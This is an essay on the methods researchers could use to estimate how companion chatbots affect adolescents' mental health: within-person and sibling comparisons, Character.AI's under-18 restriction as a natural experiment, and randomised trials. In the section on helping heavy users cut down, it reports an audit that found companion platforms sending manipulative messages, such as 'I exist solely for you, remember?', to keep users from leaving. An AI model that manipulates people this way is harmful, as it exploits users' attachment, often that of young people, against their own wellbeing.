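Suppose a companion chatbot has no effect on two girls. One always scores 10 and uses the chatbot in eight weeks out of ten. The other always scores 4 and uses it in two weeks out of ten. If researchers pool all 20 weeks, the average score is 8.8 in weeks with the chatbot and 5.2 in weeks without it, so the chatbot looks harmful. If they instead compare each girl's weeks with the chatbot to her own weeks without it, the difference is zero.

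Comparing a teenager only with himself does not remove confounders that change from week to week. In a hypothetical example, a boy's friends leave him out one week in five. He scores 9 on a distress scale in those weeks and 5 in the others. He opens Character.AI in 60% of the bad weeks and 20% of the ordinary ones, and it has no effect on him. Over 50 weeks, he averages 6.7 in the 14 weeks when he uses it and 5.4 in the 36 weeks when he doesn't. The chatbot appears to add 1.3 points because he uses it more often in bad weeks.

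Shorter intervals between measurements help establish the order of events. With a time-stamped log and daily mood ratings like TECHWISE's, researchers can check whether a boy's mood fell before or after a late-night conversation. The ratings will still miss some events. An argument at dinner could lead him to use the chatbot that evening and leave him miserable the next morning.

But short intervals are bad at detecting slow harm. Suppose each week of use permanently adds 0.1 points to a girl's score because she gradually loses touch with her friends. After 30 weeks of use, she is 3 points worse off. A comparison of neighbouring weeks would find a difference of at most 0.1 points, because the harm persists in weeks when she doesn't use the chatbot. A girl who talks to her companion for an hour every day of the study contributes nothing to the estimate because her use never varies, so the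 most devoted users may have the least influence on the result.

The simplest within-person comparison, before versus after, is also the weakest. Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, measured how people's functioning changed over their first four weeks with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Regression to the mean could account for part of any improvement, since people tend to seek that kind of help when they feel unusually bad.

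### Siblings

Siblings usually share parents, a home and a family income. If researchers compare a teenager who uses a companion chatbot with a sibling who doesn't, they remove differences in these factors without having to measure them. This is useful because postcodes and free school meal records are poor measures of family status. Full siblings also share about half of the genetic variation between people, and identical twins share nearly all of it.

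Comparing siblings does not control for whatever led one to use a companion chatbot and the other not to. One may be bullied, lonelier, or closer to their mother. Their parents may also treat them differently. Even a shared event, such as their parents' divorce, may affect a twelve-year-old differently from a sixteen-year-old.

Comparing siblings can make the remaining confounding worse. Suppose that family phone rules account for half of the variation in companion use, each adolescent's own loneliness for a quarter, and chance for the rest. Suppose also that only loneliness affects wellbeing, and that one sibling's loneliness is unrelated to the other's. Comparing siblings removes the variation due to phone rules, which was not a source of confounding. Loneliness then accounts for half of the differences in use, rather than the quarter it accounts for among unrelated adolescents, and the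 harm wrongly attributed to each extra hour of use doubles.

Age also complicates sibling comparisons. If researchers measure siblings on the same day, they may be comparing a 16-year-old with a 13-year-old, and depressive symptoms tend to become more common between those ages. If they measure them at the same age, they may be comparing a girl who was 14 in 2026 with a brother who was 14 in 2021, during the pandemic and before ChatGPT existed. Twins avoid this problem, but there are few of them. Useful pairs are also scarce among siblings generally, because one must be a heavy user and the other a non-user. If 9% of adolescents are heavy users, the rest are non-users and siblings choose independently, only about 16% of pairs qualify, and fewer do if heavy use runs in families.

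An adolescent's chatbot use is also more likely to affect a sibling than a stranger, so comparing a user with her brother may understate the harm.

### Character.AI's restriction on under-18s

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to how they were feeling. *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans* uses one to compare American states that banned phones in schools with a weighted mixture of other states whose earlier outcomes were similar. ProMarket's *School smartphone bans show no effect on youth mental health* (2026), a summary by the same researcher, calls the estimates preliminary because only three states had post-ban data.

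The main candidate for companion chatbots is Character.AI's decision to stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company announced this on 29 October 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, quotes its statement, which set these terms:

- Users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November.
- Until then, the company would limit their chat time, at first to two hours a day and then to progressively less.
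- In the meantime it would build other features for them, such as making videos, stories and streams with characters.

The company also announced a new system for checking ages. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number of affected users at about 2 million, or 10% of 20 million. The company attributed the decision partly to news reports and questions from regulators. This helps researchers because seventeen-year-olds' own moods that month did not cause them to lose access.

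Since the restriction covers all minors, there is no unaffected state to use for comparison. Researchers could use age instead. Consider two Character.AI users on 25 November 2025, one who turned 18 a month earlier and one who will turn 18 a month later. They are at nearly the same stage of life, but only the younger one loses open-ended chat. Comparing many such users on either side of the limit is called a regression discontinuity design:

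effect of the restriction = average score just under 18 − average score just over 18

Other things also change at 18, such as legal rights and access to adult health services. Researchers could make the same comparison a year earlier, when Character.AI had no such rule, to see how much difference turning 18 usually makes. They could also use difference-in-differences to compare changes in wellbeing instead of levels.

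The younger user also gets access back a month later, which is a more awkward problem. Someone who was 17 years and 9 months old when the restriction took effect could return by late February. To study three months without open-ended chat, researchers would have to choose users at least three months short of 18, who are less like the adults, and a year-long study would need even younger users.

They would also need wellbeing scores from before 29 October, because the shrinking time limit affected minors before the full restriction did. Only a study already under way by then could supply those scores. Aura's routine data would be unsuitable because they don't include exact dates of birth. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared Character.AI users just under and just over 18.

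### False ages, other apps and the loss itself

Many minors may have kept their access to Character.AI. While the company was still preparing the restriction, Hwb, a Welsh government education site, noted that users entered their own date of birth and could easily give a false one. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, describes anecdotal signs that young people still get in. The new age checks could also wrongly restrict an eighteen-year-old who chats like a fifteen-year-old. PiunikaWeb reports that anyone the system predicts to be under 18 goes straight to the restricted version and must prove otherwise, first with a selfie.

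Other minors will have moved to a different app. An invented example shows what false ages and switching do to the estimate. Everyone in the study uses Character.AI beforehand, and stopping companion use altogether lowers a depression score by 2 points. After the restriction, the seventeen-year-olds divide up like this:

| What seventeen-year-olds do | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Keep their access, using an account with an adult age | 40% |
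| Switch to another companion app | 30% |
| Stop companion use | 30% |

Among eighteen-year-olds, 10% stop on their own. The restriction has raised the share who stop by only 20 percentage points, so a 2-point benefit from stopping leaves seventeen-year-olds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points better off on average. Researchers can recover the effect of stopping by dividing 0.4 by 0.2. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting the 0.4-point gap would take about 2,450 people in each age group, or about 1,070 with adjustment for earlier scores that correlate at 0.75 with later ones.

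Researchers must also group people by their true age. If they use the age on the account, they will count the 40% of adolescents who claim to be adults as adults, and those adolescents may be the ones most attached to their companions.

The division works only if the restriction affects wellbeing solely by making people stop using the chatbot. Losing a companion may be distressing in itself. Nolan quotes Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, who criticised the company for not addressing the psychological impact of suddenly cutting off dependent young users. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports a bioethicist's fear that some might harm themselves. The company told KQED that it was phasing in the change and had given young users lists of other forums and mental health resources. Any benefit from those resources would also bias the estimate.

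Suppose that losing a particular character temporarily adds 1 point to the depression score of everyone who loses access, whether they then stop or switch. Because 60% of the seventeen-year-olds lose access, this raises their average score by 0.6 points, while the benefit of stopping lowers it by 0.4. Their average is then 0.2 points higher than that of the eighteen-year-olds. Dividing that difference by 0.2 would suggest that stopping raises a depression score by 1 point, so a harmful chatbot would appear beneficial. Waiting for the distress to fade would help, but more of the seventeen-year-olds would turn 18 in the meantime.

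There is some evidence that people become distressed when a company changes or withdraws an AI companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each of 19 such events to 14 days after it, and used forums about films, mental health and Alexa to account for wider trends. After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by about 6%. The estimated rise for suicidal thoughts was 11.5%, though its 95% interval just includes no change. The increase in stress then began to fade.

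These figures probably overstate the response to a typical change, because most changes were included only if they had provoked a documented backlash. More importantly for adolescents, the researchers pooled the 19 occasions and reported no separate result for Character.AI's restriction or for users under 18. With a two-week window, they also can't tell whether people were better off without the companion by spring.

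De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes similar research on Replika's removal of erotic role-play and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users' posts were sadder after both changes, and the response was stronger for Replika. Studies like these measure the effect of taking a companion away from someone attached to it, which is not the reverse of the effect of starting to use one. Using a companion can leave an adolescent worse off, and losing it can then cause further harm, at least for a while.

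A future restriction would be much more informative if the company introduced it in random order. According to TechPlugged's *Character.ai launches Stories as it limits open ended chat*, Character.AI began removing open-ended chat in the United States on 24 November and gradually extended the change to other regions. If a company instead drew lots to decide which minors lost access in the first week and which in the eighth, those still waiting would be a proper comparison group for seven weeks. This would still measure only the early effects of losing access, including any distress, but it would cover 13-year-olds as well as those about to turn 18.

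### What randomised trials have found

Randomisation removes hidden confounding only for the effects of what researchers assign. For example, in a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues asked adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. Each condition combined a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a kind of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). The trial found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

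A March 2025 version of the paper reports small differences. For example, people in both voice conditions were slightly less lonely at the end than those who typed (coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03). But that analysis adjusted for how long people chose to chat each day, which the assigned condition affected. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16. A text user who chats for six minutes is therefore keener than most text users, while an engaging-voice user who does so is typical. Comparing the two brings back differences between the groups that randomisation had removed.

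In the trial's best-known finding, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier (β = 0.03), socialised less (β = −0.05) and were more emotionally dependent on it (β = 0.10), after adjustment for their scores at the start. Participants chose how much extra time to spend, so this finding is observational even though the trial was randomised, and it has the same weaknesses as other observational evidence. For example, a woman who falls out with a friend in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

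On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised less. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since everyone in the trial used a chatbot.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure that covers belonging and satisfaction with relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the study could easily have missed a harm half that size.

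Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted more social connection tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who saw it that way reported a larger impact on their relationships. This is again an association within the trial, because the researchers did not assign anyone a view of Replika. Their measure of impact counts helpful and harmful effects alike.

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In the two-week trial of 296 university students that UBC describes, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It did not fall among those who talked to a chatbot or kept a journal. The chatbot did no harm compared with a journal, but a student who talks to it instead of a new classmate misses a benefit. De Freitas points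 out that the students had briefly met their partners in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, both of which would favour the human partner.

Some trials have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a chatbot every day for a week, and on four of the seven days they were less lonely just after the conversation than a control group. De Freitas, who worked on that study, calls the relief temporary because it did not build up from one session to the next. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports improved wellbeing in a trial of a chatbot that researchers designed for the purpose, which may be quite different from one built by a company that earns money from long conversations.

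None of these trials tested anything close to a year of heavy use by a fifteen-year-old. Fang's participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole study. An adolescent at the threshold for heavy use, 30 minutes a day, would reach that total in five days. Guingrich and Graziano required three and a half hours, which she would reach in a week. If harm comes from lost sleep or neglected friends, ten minutes a day for three weeks is unlikely to cause it.

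The participants also talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to, and 71.5% of those in Fang's trial had never used a companion chatbot before. Suppose that heavy companion use adds 3 points to the depression scores of people who would seek it out, and nothing to anyone else's. If 5% of a trial's participants are such people, a perfectly run trial would find an average effect of 0.15 points, even if it lasted a year. The people most at risk may also want a particular character, such as a boyfriend they have developed over months, and a trial that assigns everyone the same chatbot can't reproduce that. The participants were also adults, with an average age of 40 in Fang's trial and 34 in Guingrich and Graziano's.

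### Helping heavy users cut down

A trial that helps existing heavy users cut down is easier to justify than one that assigns adolescents to start using a companion. Researchers could recruit adolescents who want to use their companion less, give a random half help straight away, and offer it to the others six months later. Those who wait would carry on much as they would have without the trial, although researchers would need a plan for anyone who became seriously unwell.

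The help might consist of a time limit that falls each week, regular calls with a counsellor and a plan for the evenings. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, the study of teen-relevant Reddit posts, recommends technical and emotional support for people leaving a companion. The apps can make leaving harder. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used manipulative messages when people tried to end a conversation, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" A counsellor could warn adolescents to expect this.

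A trial of this kind would estimate the effect of offering help to heavy users who want to cut down. Suppose that 40% of those offered help stop using companions within six months, compared with 10% of those still waiting for it, and that stopping lowers a depression score by 3 points. The group offered help would then score 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points lower on average. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the trial would need about 480 adolescents in each group, or about 210 with adjustment for earlier scores. Recruiting that many would be feasible but hard, because few adolescents use companions heavily.

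Researchers could then divide 0.9 by 0.3 to estimate the effect of stopping, as in the Character.AI example. Again, the estimate is right only if the help works entirely by reducing chatbot use. A weekly call from a kind adult might cheer up a lonely fourteen-year-old even if she kept using Replika as much as before. Giving the waiting group the same number of calls about something else, such as study habits, would solve most of this problem.

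Adolescents would know which group they were in, and those who hoped to feel better might report that they did. Sleep recorded by a phone or wristband is less open to this bias than answers to a questionnaire.

Even a well-run trial of cutting down could not establish how starting to use a companion affects adolescents. Those who lost friends during a year with a chatbot may not regain them when they stop, so a trial could find no benefit from cutting down even though the chatbot had harmed them. Someone who misses their companion may feel worse at two weeks and better at six months, so researchers should measure wellbeing at both points. Adolescents who volunteer to cut down probably already suspect that the chatbot is bad for them. Heavy users who are happy with their companions won't sign up, so the trial would provide no direct evidence about them.
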